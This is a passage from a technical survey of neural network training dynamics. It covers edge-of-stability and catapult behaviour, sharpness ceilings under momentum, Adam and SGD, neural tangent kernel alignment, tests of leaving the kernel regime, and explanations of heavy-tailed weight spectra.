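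The oscillation thus penalizes sharpness, and its average strength σ² has exactly the value needed to cancel progressive sharpening. Equivalently, the flow removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. When several eigenvalues are at the limit set by the step size, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The derivation is informal, but its predictions were accurate. In one run, a vision Transformer trained at η = 0.01 reached a sharpness of 200 after about 2900 steps, and a second eigenvalue also reached 200 about 700 steps later. The averaged flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while ordinary gradient flow, which has no sharpness penalty, drifted further and further from them. The theory covers only full-batch training.

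### A single event or a lasting balance

The catapult and the edge of stability both involve oscillations that reduce the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the edge of stability might be an endless series of very small catapults. The central-flow paper treats the two as similar when one eigenvalue is at the ceiling but describes more complicated behaviour when several are.

The catapult model lacks the progressive sharpening seen at the edge of stability. When ηλ is below 4, λ can only fall in this model, so it does not rise again once training is stable. ηλ ended at 0.18, far below the ceiling of 2. At the edge of stability, descent keeps raising the sharpness and the oscillations keep lowering it, which holds it near 2/η for thousands of steps. One run can show both, with a catapult in the first few steps followed by a slow rise to the ceiling.

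A low top eigenvalue at the end of training can mean that the network went through an early catapult or that its sharpness never rose much. A value near 2/η shows that the network reached the stability limit, but little else about it.

### Momentum, Adam and mini-batches

Other training procedures put upper limits on different quantities. In the table, β is the momentum coefficient, the weight the update gives to earlier gradients.

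| Training procedure | Quantity at the ceiling | Ceiling | With β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η | 2/η |
| Gradient descent with momentum | sharpness | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η |
| Full-batch Adam | preconditioned sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η) | 38/η |
| SGD | batch sharpness | 2/η | 2/η |
| SGD with momentum, small batches | batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 0.2/η |
| SGD with momentum, large batches | batch sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 3.8/η |

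#### Adam

The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and P is the diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides the gradient's coordinates. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that it settles at the value in the table when several image networks are trained with full-batch Adam. At extremely small learning rates, it sometimes levelled off earlier. For seven related optimizers, it settled near each optimizer's own threshold.

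The ordinary sharpness often kept rising during this phase. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses its ceiling, the weights oscillate and the gradients grow. This increases Adam's divisors, which is enough to restore stability even if the curvature of the loss stays the same. Cohen and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network with the preconditioner P frozen, and the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising. So under Adam, η does not set a fixed ceiling for the NTK's top eigenvalue.

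A larger learning rate still tends to produce a flatter solution with Adam. At small rates, Adam's divisors adjust to keep training stable. At larger rates, the weights also move to a region of lower curvature, as they do in a catapult. For the same training speed, Adam found much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum.

The analysis above treats Adam's divisors as constant over short periods. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lets them change. It analyses Adam's exact steps on quadratic losses and finds that a different quantity, the "active curvature", determines stability.

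#### Mini-batch SGD

With small batches, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lead to lower values. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does reach 2/η. They define the batch sharpness as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch B. It measures the curvature that each batch's own loss has in the direction of its own step. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size.

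Batch sharpness can be far larger than ordinary sharpness. With squared loss and one example per batch, the Gauss-Newton part of H_B is ∇f∇fᵀ and g_B is parallel to ∇f, so the curvature along g_B is K(x, x). For the tanh network of the four-way comparison, this is about 2.2, compared with a full-batch sharpness of 0.007. With batches of 32 examples whose gradients are nearly orthogonal, batch sharpness is about 2.2/32 ≈ 0.07, which puts the limit at η ≈ 29, not far above the companion SGD run's 24.

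*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) uses a formula for linear models in which the largest stable learning rate of SGD depends on every Hessian eigenvalue λᵢ. For small batches of size B, the rate must be below 2B/Σᵢλᵢ. The eigenvalues here sum to about 2.2, so with B = 32 the bound is again about 29. The stability of SGD can therefore depend on all the eigenvalues, while the stability of full-batch descent depends only on the largest.

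SGD also oscillates because its gradients vary from batch to batch, which keeps the weights moving around the minimum even when the loss is very flat. To distinguish this oscillation from the kind caused by curvature, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the learning rate or the batch size partway through training. The change triggered a catapult only if the batch sharpness had already reached 2/η.

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness settles lower. They add gradient noise of variance σ_q² along the top eigenvector to the equations of Damian and colleagues. For the sharpness to stay constant on average, the mean of x² must still be 2a/b. But the noise now supplies part of that oscillation, adding η²σ_q² to x² at every step, so the rest of the update has to shrink x. This requires a negative y, and solving for it gives a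 sharpness of about

2/η − ηbσ_q²/(4a).

Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ_q² and so doubles the gap, if a and b stay the same. But a and b may change, since both depend on the weights that training has reached. Liao and colleagues report that the predicted gaps agree well with measured ones in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

Momentum raises the ceiling on curvature when batches are large, as it does in full-batch training, but amplifies the noise and lowers the ceiling when batches are small. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found these two ceilings, shown in the last rows of the table, in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. At β = 0.9 they differ by a factor of 19, so the learning rate and momentum coefficient are not enough to predict the curvature that SGD will reach.

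### When sharpness and the kernel eigenvalue part company

Approximating the sharpness by λ_max(K)/n assumes squared loss and small residuals. In the catapult model, the residual term of the Hessian has eigenvalues ±f/√h, which grow from ±0.1 at the start to ±0.91 at step 4, while λ falls from 3 to 2.20. The kernel eigenvalue is then only a rough guide to the sharpness, at the time when sharpness matters most for stability. The two usually agree well later in training, and *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) uses this agreement to study how the kernel's eigenvectors become more aligned with the labels at the edge of stability.

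Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, causes a more lasting separation between the sharpness and K. With two classes, the Gauss-Newton matrix weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. As p approaches 1, the sharpness can fall while K keeps growing.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from cars and observed that, near the end of training, the sharpness dropped while the top eigenvalue of K/n was still rising. With this loss, 2/η limits the top eigenvalue of the weighted matrix, not that of the kernel itself. If every example had p = 0.99, the top eigenvalue of K/n could reach about 200/η before the sharpness reached 2/η.

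### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss followed by a quick recovery. Li and colleagues recorded spikes in a small tanh network, a convolutional network and two VGG networks. In the runs they examined closely, the loss rose while the sharpness was above 2/η and fell once the sharpness dropped below it, as expected from the toy valley. They attribute the quick recovery to the fact that a spike mostly causes smooth, slowly varying changes to the output, which networks learn quickly.

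The spikes may also affect the weight spectrum. Li and colleagues found that the incoming weights of different hidden units tended to turn towards the same direction during spikes, which would concentrate the weight matrix's singular values in fewer directions. This happened without mini-batch noise. The link to sharpness is a correlation.

Loss spikes can occur even when the curvature doesn't change. Tian and Paquette produced them with SGD and Adam in linear regression, where the Hessian is constant. The i-th underlying input coordinate had a standard deviation of i^(−0.9), so the first coordinate accounted for more than half of the total variance. With i^(−0.3), its share was below 1%, and training at too high a learning rate diverged without spiking first. When a few directions dominate, the noise from individual examples no longer averages out, and the loss of a run close to its stability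 limit can temporarily depart from its expected value.

They also studied a Transformer language model in which setting Adam's β₂ close to 1, which makes Adam's divisors adapt slowly, caused spikes. Two runs with the same data order but different initial weights spiked at different steps, so removing a few unusual training examples would not have solved the problem. A simulation that started from a saved checkpoint and treated each layer as a linear regression correctly predicted the unstable behaviour. Changing β₂ during training based on measurements from the run avoided the spikes and improved performance.

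## Kernel eigenvectors that turn toward the labels, and what counts as leaving the kernel regime

The step size can limit the largest NTK eigenvalue, but this limit does not determine which functions the kernel favours. That depends on the eigenvectors too. Let λ_k and u_k be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the NTK on the training set, and let a_k = (y·u_k)²/‖y‖² be the share of the label vector y that lies along u_k. The shares sum to 1, and the kernel-target alignment becomes

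KTA = Σ λ_k a_k / √(Σ λ_k²).

KTA can therefore rise because an eigenvector already well aligned with the labels gains a larger eigenvalue relative to the others, or because the eigenvectors rotate so that those with large eigenvalues align better with the labels.

### Larger steps and better-aligned kernels

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*, trained several networks with full-batch gradient descent on squared loss. They trained each network from the same initial weights at several learning rates and stopped every run at roughly the same training loss, so a better fit to the training data cannot explain differences in kernel alignment. Larger learning rates gave a higher final KTA and moved the label shares a_k toward the leading eigenvectors. They call this movement alignment shift.

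The simplest case was a two-layer linear network with 400 inputs and 400 hidden units, trained on 200 Gaussian examples. The inputs varied most in three directions, and the labels were a linear function of the inputs. The kernel's final eigenvalues, divided by its Frobenius norm, were similar at all learning rates, so the higher KTA came mainly from the label shares, which a histogram of the eigenvalues would not show.

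The second network had three hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 GeLU units (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 2000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, labeled ±1. At η = 0.1, KTA rose fastest while sharpness was falling.

| Steps | Sharpness | Total change in KTA | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falling | +0.0086 | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | rising | +0.0065 | +0.0003 |
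| 96–102 | falling | +0.0287 | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | rising | −0.0210 | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | falling | +0.0195 | +0.0065 |

KTA rose by 0.057 over the 12 steps when sharpness fell and dropped by 0.015 over the 36 steps when sharpness rose. In a small vision Transformer trained at η = 0.01, KTA rose in stages, gaining 0.021 over 55 steps of falling sharpness and losing 0.010 over 240 steps of rising sharpness.

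Larger learning rates also gave better alignment in a VGG network, a residual network and a small BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. They did so too when Jiang and colleagues trained the GeLU network using SGD with batches of 256 or 1024. However, sharpness doesn't rise and fall in clear cycles under SGD, so the evidence linking alignment to falling sharpness comes from full-batch training.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the falling sharpness causes the alignment. The averaged flow that approximates gradient descent at the edge of stability is ordinary gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness. They followed this flow for the GeLU network and removed the penalty at three times. Each time, KTA then stayed lower than on the penalised path. Only the penalty differed between the two paths, so this is better evidence of a causal link than the timing alone.

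### Why lower sharpness favours the label direction

The two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Its output is W₂W₁x, and its NTK is

K = ‖W₂‖² XᵀX + XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X,

where the columns of X are the inputs. When training starts from small weights, both layers soon become nearly rank one. Then W₁X ≈ uvᵀ and W₂ ≈ cuᵀ for a fixed unit vector u, the outputs on the training set are cv, and

K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ.

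The first term depends only on the inputs. The second has a single direction v, which approaches the direction of y as the network fits the labels. The ratio α = ‖v‖²/c² measures the balance between the two terms.

If λ₁ is now the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the sharpness is approximately λ₁c²/n, so reducing the sharpness means reducing c. A network that still fits the labels must compensate with a longer v, because cv ≈ y. This gives α ≈ ‖y‖²/c⁴. When gradient descent holds the sharpness at 2/η, c² is about 2n/(ηλ₁), and therefore

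α ≈ ‖y‖²λ₁²η²/(4n²).

Doubling the learning rate η quadruples α, as long as the term vvᵀ contributes little to the sharpness. This scaling does not apply if η is too small for the sharpness to reach 2/η.

Jiang and colleagues follow c and v through one cycle at the edge of stability. Let e = cv − y be the error and e₁ its component along the top eigenvector of XᵀX.

1. While the sharpness is below 2/η, both c² and ‖v‖² grow.
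2. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, e₁ changes sign at every step and grows in size.
3. When the error is large enough, c² starts to fall, but ‖v‖² keeps growing.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillation dies down. The outputs return close to the labels, with a larger α than before the drop.

In the third phase, e₁ changes ‖v‖² at each step by

(ηλ₁e₁²/n) · (ηλ₁c²/n − 2),

apart from a smaller term that depends on the labels. This is positive exactly when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The positive part is proportional to η², so it disappears from analyses that treat training as continuous.

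The proof that α increases over the whole drop in sharpness assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable and that the loss is no higher after the drop than before it. It also assumes that the data have a few large eigenvalues above a nearly flat tail, and that the labels are almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector of XᵀX. If the labels already lay along that eigenvector, the kernel's alignment could not increase much.

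As α grows, the eigenvector most aligned with the labels moves up the ranking by eigenvalue. In one numerical example, Jiang and colleagues take 100 examples for which XᵀX has eigenvalues 300, 150 and 98 copies of 100, and they choose the label direction at random. This direction barely overlaps with the first two eigenvectors, so adding α times the projection onto it produces an eigenvector close to the labels, with an eigenvalue of about 100 + α. That eigenvector ranks third until its eigenvalue passes 150 at about α = 50, then second until it passes 300 at about α = 200, and first after that.

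If the labels overlap equally with all the original eigenvectors, KTA rises smoothly through both crossings, from 0.10 at α = 0 to 0.15 at α = 50 and 0.28 at α = 200. The top eigenvector's alignment with the labels can therefore jump suddenly because two directions swap ranks, even when the kernel changes only slightly.

### From alignment to test error

To connect alignment with generalisation, Jiang and colleagues use an earlier error bound proportional to √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n). Written in terms of the label shares,

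yᵀK⁻¹y = ‖y‖² Σ a_k/λ_k,

so labels along large eigenvalues contribute little. Moving all of the labels from an eigenvalue of 100 to one of 300 would divide the bound by √3. Multiplying the whole kernel by 3 would do the same without changing what it can learn, so Jiang and colleagues divide yᵀK⁻¹y by ‖y‖² times the Frobenius norm of K⁻¹. In the linear network, the normalised quantity dropped suddenly when the sharpness fell, and it dropped further at larger learning rates.

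The measured improvement in test loss was small. In one comparison at equal values of η times the number of steps, the test loss was 1.211 at η = 0.8 and 1.199 at η = 1.2. The bound also assumes that the kernel was chosen without using the labels, an assumption that training violates.

With 400 input dimensions and 200 examples, the linear network can fit any labels, including random ones. The term vvᵀ would then align with the random labels, and KTA could rise even though the network had learned nothing useful. High alignment on the training set is good evidence of generalisation only if the kernel also performs well on new data.

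### Catapults and the gradients with respect to the inputs

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, also connect drops in the top NTK eigenvalue with feature learning, but they measure a different matrix. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ)∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the gradients are with respect to the input x and not the weights. Its leading eigenvectors are the input directions in which the output changes most. For the function x₁x₂ with independent inputs of unit variance, the expected matrix has a 1 in each of the first two diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the trained network's G and that of the true function. For real images, where nobody knows the true function, Zhu and colleagues used a state-of-the-art model instead.

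For their first result, they trained a five-layer fully connected network on 128 CIFAR-10 images at η = 6. This is above the stability threshold of 3.6, which is n/λ_max(K) because their loss has no factor of ½. The part of the loss along the top five NTK eigenvectors spiked, while the rest fell almost steadily. This helps explain why the loss recovers quickly, since most of what the network has learned lies outside the unstable directions.

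With SGD, each batch has its own threshold. In three kinds of network, η was above the current batch's threshold in about 95% to 97% of the steps at which the training loss rose. Smaller batches vary more and cross the threshold more often. On one synthetic dataset, they also gave better alignment and lower test loss:

| Batch size | Test loss | AGOP alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
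| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |

These runs used a learning rate of half the full-batch threshold. At one fortieth of the threshold, batch size had little effect on test performance, which suggests that small batches are not enough by themselves. Zhu and colleagues also produced repeated catapults without batch noise by raising the learning rate several times during full-batch training. Again, runs with more catapults had higher AGOP alignment and lower test error. The benefit disappeared when the target depended on all input directions, a kind of target that a kernel method can already learn well.

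Jiang and colleagues dispute how general this link is. In their two-layer linear network, KTA rose sharply at the edge of stability, but AGOP alignment did not rise significantly. This may be because a linear network computes f(x) = w·x, so its input gradient is w everywhere and AGOP alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between w and the true coefficient vector. Halving c and doubling v makes α sixteen times as large but leaves w, and therefore AGOP alignment, unchanged.

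The two results are therefore compatible. AGOP depends only on the function the network computes, while the NTK also depends on how the weights produce it. This also makes the correlation between AGOP alignment and test error less surprising, because a network close to the true function will usually have input gradients similar to that function's. Jiang and colleagues compared the two alignments only in the linear network, where the function can change little once it fits the labels.

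### Measuring how far the kernel has moved

A network leaves the kernel regime when it stops following its linear model around the initial weights. The simplest measure of this is the relative change ‖K − K₀‖_F/‖K₀‖_F, where K is the current NTK and K₀ is the initial one, but this is also nonzero when only the kernel's scale changes. If training only multiplied K₀ by a changing positive factor, a network trained with small steps would pass through the same functions as the linear model at a different speed, on both training and test inputs.

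Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* by defining kernel distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices. KTA is the same cosine, taken between K and yyᵀ. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel turned quickly during the first few epochs, then kept turning at a slower, roughly constant speed. It slowed in the same way when the learning rate stayed constant.

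The distance can miss a small but important change. Suppose there are 2000 examples and K₀ = 2I, whose eigenvalue of 2 is roughly typical of the tanh network's NTK. The table compares doubling this kernel with adding 10 times the projection onto the label vector to it.

| Measure | Kernel doubled | 10 added along the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Kernel distance | 0 | 0.006 |
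| KTA, initially 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.133 |
| Speed of fitting the labels | 2 times | 6 times |

Relative change is nine times as large for the harmless rescaling as for the adaptation to the labels. Kernel distance ranks the two changes correctly, but its value for the adaptation, 0.006, would be easy to dismiss. Only KTA shows the adaptation clearly. No eigenvector needs to rotate in this example, because every vector is an eigenvector of 2I. Rotation alone is therefore not a reliable criterion, and KTA can increase sixfold while the bulk stays unchanged.

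### How far the weights move

In the infinite-width limit of the NTK parameterisation, each hidden unit's weights move a distance of order 1/√h, where h is the width. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) therefore looks for ways to make each unit move much further. At finite width, though, this distance can be a misleading measure of whether a network has left the kernel regime. Exchanging hidden units together with their output weights can move the weights a long way without changing the function or the kernel. A rank-one update can also be small in Frobenius norm and still change the activations a lot.

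Chizat and colleagues derive a criterion that accounts for how quickly the gradients change. For squared loss, it is

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²,

where Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at the start of training. If κ is much smaller than 1, the loss can fall substantially before the gradients change much, so training is lazy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a large κ does not prove that the network leaves the kernel regime.

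The guarantee also requires small steps. In the catapult example with h = 100, f = 1 and λ = 3, the second derivative has norm 1/√h = 0.1, so κ is 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03. Yet at η = 1 the NTK fell from 3 to about 0.18. The criterion does not include the learning rate, so it cannot predict this drop.

### Comparing the network with its linear model

The gap in test error between a network and its NTK is closer to what people usually want to know. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that a network's test error approached that of its NTK at sufficiently small learning rates. A deep network had lower test error than a shallow one at small rates, but the shallow one had lower test error when each used its best rate.

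In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They trained convolutional networks to classify images as dogs or horses, using the NTK parameterisation and learning rates at which the linear models were also stable. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples.

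| Model | Exponent | Reduction in error with 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Initial empirical NTK | 0.185 | 1.5 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 1.6 times |
| Network, η reduced 10 times | 0.262 | 1.8 times |
| Network, default η | 0.307 | 2.0 times |
| Network, η increased 3 times | 0.333 | 2.2 times |

The advantage over the fixed kernel thus grew with η even though every rate was below the initial stability threshold, so a network can leave the kernel regime without a catapult. Very large widths returned the network to that regime. With 4000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it toward that of the infinite-width NTK.

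A gap in test error can also have causes other than feature learning. Chizat and colleagues obtained 89.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a wide VGG-11 and 61.7% with its linearised version. But the linearised network reached only 61.0% on its training data, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary one. They attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some NTK eigenvalues were so small that training along the corresponding directions was extremely slow. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%, so the 28-point gap overstates how much the network gained by learning features.

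The gap can even have the wrong sign, as it did for the two networks with an unchanged bulk in Wang and colleagues' four-way comparison. In such cases, a mismatch with the linear model is not evidence of useful feature learning.

After a single gradient step with η of order 1, the spectrum can have an outlier and the refitted network can outperform its initial features, even though Gaussian equivalence still limits it to the teacher's linear part. A lower error than the initial kernel's therefore doesn't establish nonlinear learning. To detect nonlinear learning, one has to compare the network's error with the lowest error a linear function can achieve.

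### Testing the trained kernel

Another approach is to fit a new model with the trained kernel. Fort and colleagues trained a network normally for some number of epochs, then replaced it with its linear model at that point and continued training. When they switched after three or four epochs, the linear model's test error was at least three times lower than with the initial kernel. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs was enough for it to match the fully trained network.

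They also continued the original network at a very small learning rate from the same starting points. When the switch came within the first few epochs, the nonlinear network still beat the linear model. So small steps were not enough to keep these finite networks in the kernel regime.

Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, used the trained NTK in a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. For fully connected networks on handwritten digits and a small VGG-style network on photographs of cats and dogs, the trained kernel classified test images much better than the initial kernel and, for much of training, better than the network that produced it. At that stage the network had learned useful features but was not yet combining them in the best way.

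When Long trained networks to the same low training loss at different learning rates, larger rates produced kernels with lower test error. This supports the findings of Jiang and colleagues, using a measure that does not improve just because a network has memorised its training labels.

Fort and colleagues found that the kernel improves in a burst and then nearly plateaus, but Vyas and colleagues found that it improves steadily throughout most of training. They also found that the kernel kept improving as they trained the network on more examples. Part of the disagreement may come from the scale of the plots, because an error that falls as a power of time drops quickly at first on linear axes but steadily on logarithmic ones.

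The initial kernel can still be informative after a network has left the kernel regime. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the alignment between a task and the initial NTK ranks tasks well by how difficult they are for deep networks. A fixed kernel can thus predict which tasks are easy even when it badly underestimates how well the network will do on them.

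The most direct way to test whether a network has left the kernel regime is to compare its predictions with those of its linear model on the same test inputs, since two models can have equal test errors but make different mistakes. If the learning rate is above the linear model's stability limit, the linear model must be trained with a smaller one or solved with the exact kernel-regression formula. The comparison then no longer isolates the effect of nonlinearity at a fixed learning rate.

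## Heavy-tailed weight spectra and their competing explanations

Many large trained networks have heavy-tailed weight spectra. The three main proposed causes are gradient noise, large optimizer steps, and structure in the task. Comparing these explanations requires measuring how heavy a tail is, and the usual measure is easy to misinterpret.

### Fitting the tail exponent

A spectrum has a power-law tail if, above some cutoff, the density of eigenvalues λ is proportional to λ^(−α). On a log-log plot of the density, the tail is a straight line with slope −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues above the cutoff are more than ten times the cutoff, while at α = 4 only one in a thousand is.

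The Hill estimator computes α from the k largest eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_k, with the next one as the cutoff:

α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ_{k+1}).

The user has to choose k, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method chooses the cutoff automatically. It tries many cutoffs, fits α at each, and keeps the one with the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2025) used both methods and warn that the first is prone to bias and the second to high variance.

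Both methods return an exponent even when there is no power law. For the untrained 1500 by 1000 matrix of the running example, the Hill formula gives α ≈ 2.45 with the cutoff at the median eigenvalue, which looks like a heavy tail. With the cutoff at the top tenth of the eigenvalues, it gives about 7.4. A true power law would give roughly the same value at both cutoffs, so an exponent means little unless it stays about the same when the cutoff changes.

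A second problem is that the Hill estimate is noisy for small layers. For independent draws from a power law, its standard error is about (α − 1)/√k, where k is the number of draws. Eigenvalues are not independent, so this is only a guide. At α = 3, the error is about 0.09 for 500 eigenvalues but 0.63 for ten. A layer with ten outputs has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues. With so few, one outlier can change the estimate substantially. Making the largest of ten eigenvalues 100 times larger lowers the estimate from 3 to about 2.0, whereas the same change among 500 lowers it only to 2.96.

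Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method on random matrices whose entries had known power-law tails and found it reasonably reliable only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5. Finite matrices also have short tails. When the density of the entries fell as the fourth power, most of the spectrum covered only one or two powers of ten, which makes a power law hard to distinguish from other curves.

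One safeguard is to fit a Gaussian matrix of the same dimensions in the same way. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* reports this comparison for 168 weight matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The Hill exponent was lower than the Gaussian baseline in 94% of the matrices, and the average over all 168 was 1.56 below the baseline. The tails in this model are therefore not just an artefact of the fit, but the comparison does not show that they follow a power law.

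### Martin and Mahoney's phases

Martin and Mahoney brought heavy-tailed weight spectra to wide attention by examining pretrained networks. They also retrained LeNet5, a small digit classifier from 1998, and found that the spectrum of its first fully connected layer had a Marchenko-Pastur bulk ending near 3.5 and outliers reaching about 25. The spectra of larger image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG had no clear bulk edge, and the power-law exponents fitted to them were mostly between 2 and 3.5.

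Martin and Mahoney write a trained weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. They define five phases in which the signal becomes stronger and more complex, and a sixth that describes a failure. They also use the phases to compare finished networks, so a single training run need not pass through all of them.

Martin and Mahoney then produced the five main phases in one layer by changing only the batch size. They trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. The table describes the spectra of a fully connected layer's 4096 by 384 weight matrix, averaged over ten runs.

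| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | fits the Marchenko-Pastur law | 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | some eigenvalues just past the edge | 100 |
| Bulk and spikes | clearly separated outliers | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | bulk edge dissolving into a tail | between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | no usable bulk edge | 2 |
| Rank collapse | many eigenvalues at zero | not reached by changing batch size |

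Test accuracy was higher with small batches than with large ones. Martin and Mahoney suggest that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data, which large batches average away.

The experiment shows that batch size can change the shape of the spectrum, but it doesn't show why. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes 100 updates with batches of 500 and 25,000 with batches of 2. The small-batch runs therefore took many more steps at the same learning rate, as well as having noisier gradients. Training accuracy fell once the batch size exceeded about 100, so some of the large-batch networks had also learned less of their training set. The classification of spectra was partly visual. For example, the spectrum at a batch size of 2 counted as heavy-tailed because its curvature had changed and the bulk almost touched the outliers.

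### Gradient noise

The oldest of the three explanations starts from the weights themselves. Suppose a single weight x changes at each step according to

x′ = ax + b,

where a and b are random numbers drawn afresh each time. If a is always 0.9 and b is Gaussian, x settles into a Gaussian distribution. If a varies and sometimes exceeds 1, a run of large factors can carry x far beyond its usual size.

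For example, let b = 1, and let a be 2 with probability 1/5 and 1/2 with probability 4/5. Usually x shrinks. To reach a size of 2ᵏ, it needs about k more doublings than halvings, and each extra doubling makes the event four times rarer. The probability that x exceeds t = 2ᵏ is therefore proportional to 4^(−k), which is t^(−2). (The tail of this example also has a slight ripple, because every factor is a power of 2.) In general, the probability falls as t^(−μ), where μ solves

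E|a|^μ = 1.

Here (1/5)·2² + (4/5)·2^(−2) = 1, so μ = 2. This tail comes from the multiplicative noise, the randomness in a. The noise b alone would not create it.

SGD has multiplicative noise because each batch has its own curvature. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, analyse linear regression, where every example appears only once. With batches of B inputs uᵢ, the weight vector's distance e from the solution changes as

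e ← (I − (η/B) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ) e + noise,

so the matrix in brackets takes the role of a. For Gaussian inputs with variance σ² in each of d coordinates, they prove that μ solves the same kind of equation, with |a| replaced by the factor by which the matrix stretches a fixed unit vector. The average square of this factor is

1 − 2ησ² + η²σ⁴(d + B + 1)/B.

Setting it equal to 1 gives the learning rate at which μ = 2:

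η_crit = 2B / (σ²(d + B + 1)).

The weights have finite variance when the learning rate η is below η_crit. Above η_crit, their variance is infinite, but they still settle into a stationary distribution if η is below a second, higher limit. For d = 100 and σ = 1, η_crit is about 0.02 with a batch size of 1 and 0.33 with a batch size of 20.

If B is much smaller than d, the condition becomes η/B = 2/(σ²d), so the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines whether the variance is finite. Tian and Paquette use the same condition as the stability limit for small-batch SGD. If B is much larger than d, η_crit approaches 2/σ², the limit for full-batch gradient descent, which doesn't depend on B. When μ ≥ 1, a higher η, a smaller B or a larger σ² makes the tail heavier.

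Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks by training a three-layer network on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1 to 10. The estimated μ fell in every layer as η/B rose. In an 11-layer VGG network, layers 2 to 8 showed the same trend, while layers 1, 9 and 10 looked Gaussian. Their estimator cannot distinguish a Gaussian from a power law with μ above 2, so those three layers could have any tail with finite variance.

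*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) proves that multiplicative noise also produces heavy-tailed weights in a much larger class of models than linear regression, including non-convex ones, and for optimizers including momentum and Adam. The paper gives no explicit formula for how μ depends on η and B.

#### From weight values to eigenvalues

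These results describe weight values, and getting from there to eigenvalues takes another assumption. If the entries of W are independent and their probability of exceeding t falls as t^(−μ), with μ below 4, random matrix theory gives a spectral exponent of

α = 1 + μ/2

for very large matrices. An exponent of 2.5 would thus need μ = 3. Wang and colleagues' untrained network with Cauchy weights is an example of extreme independent entries creating a tail in a spectrum (there, of the CK). But the entries of a trained matrix are not independent, and Martin and Mahoney stress that a heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply heavy-tailed entries.

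The tail in the regression model describes the distribution over many repeated runs, which can differ greatly from the distribution of weights within one run. In a single run, the same random matrices multiply the whole weight vector, so a streak of growth enlarges all of it together. If the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the direction of e is uniformly random. When d is large, a histogram of the coordinates of e would therefore look Gaussian even in an extreme run, and only the length of e would be unusual. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues avoid this problem in their network experiments by treating the weights in a layer as independent draws, which earlier theory supports for infinitely wide two-layer networks.

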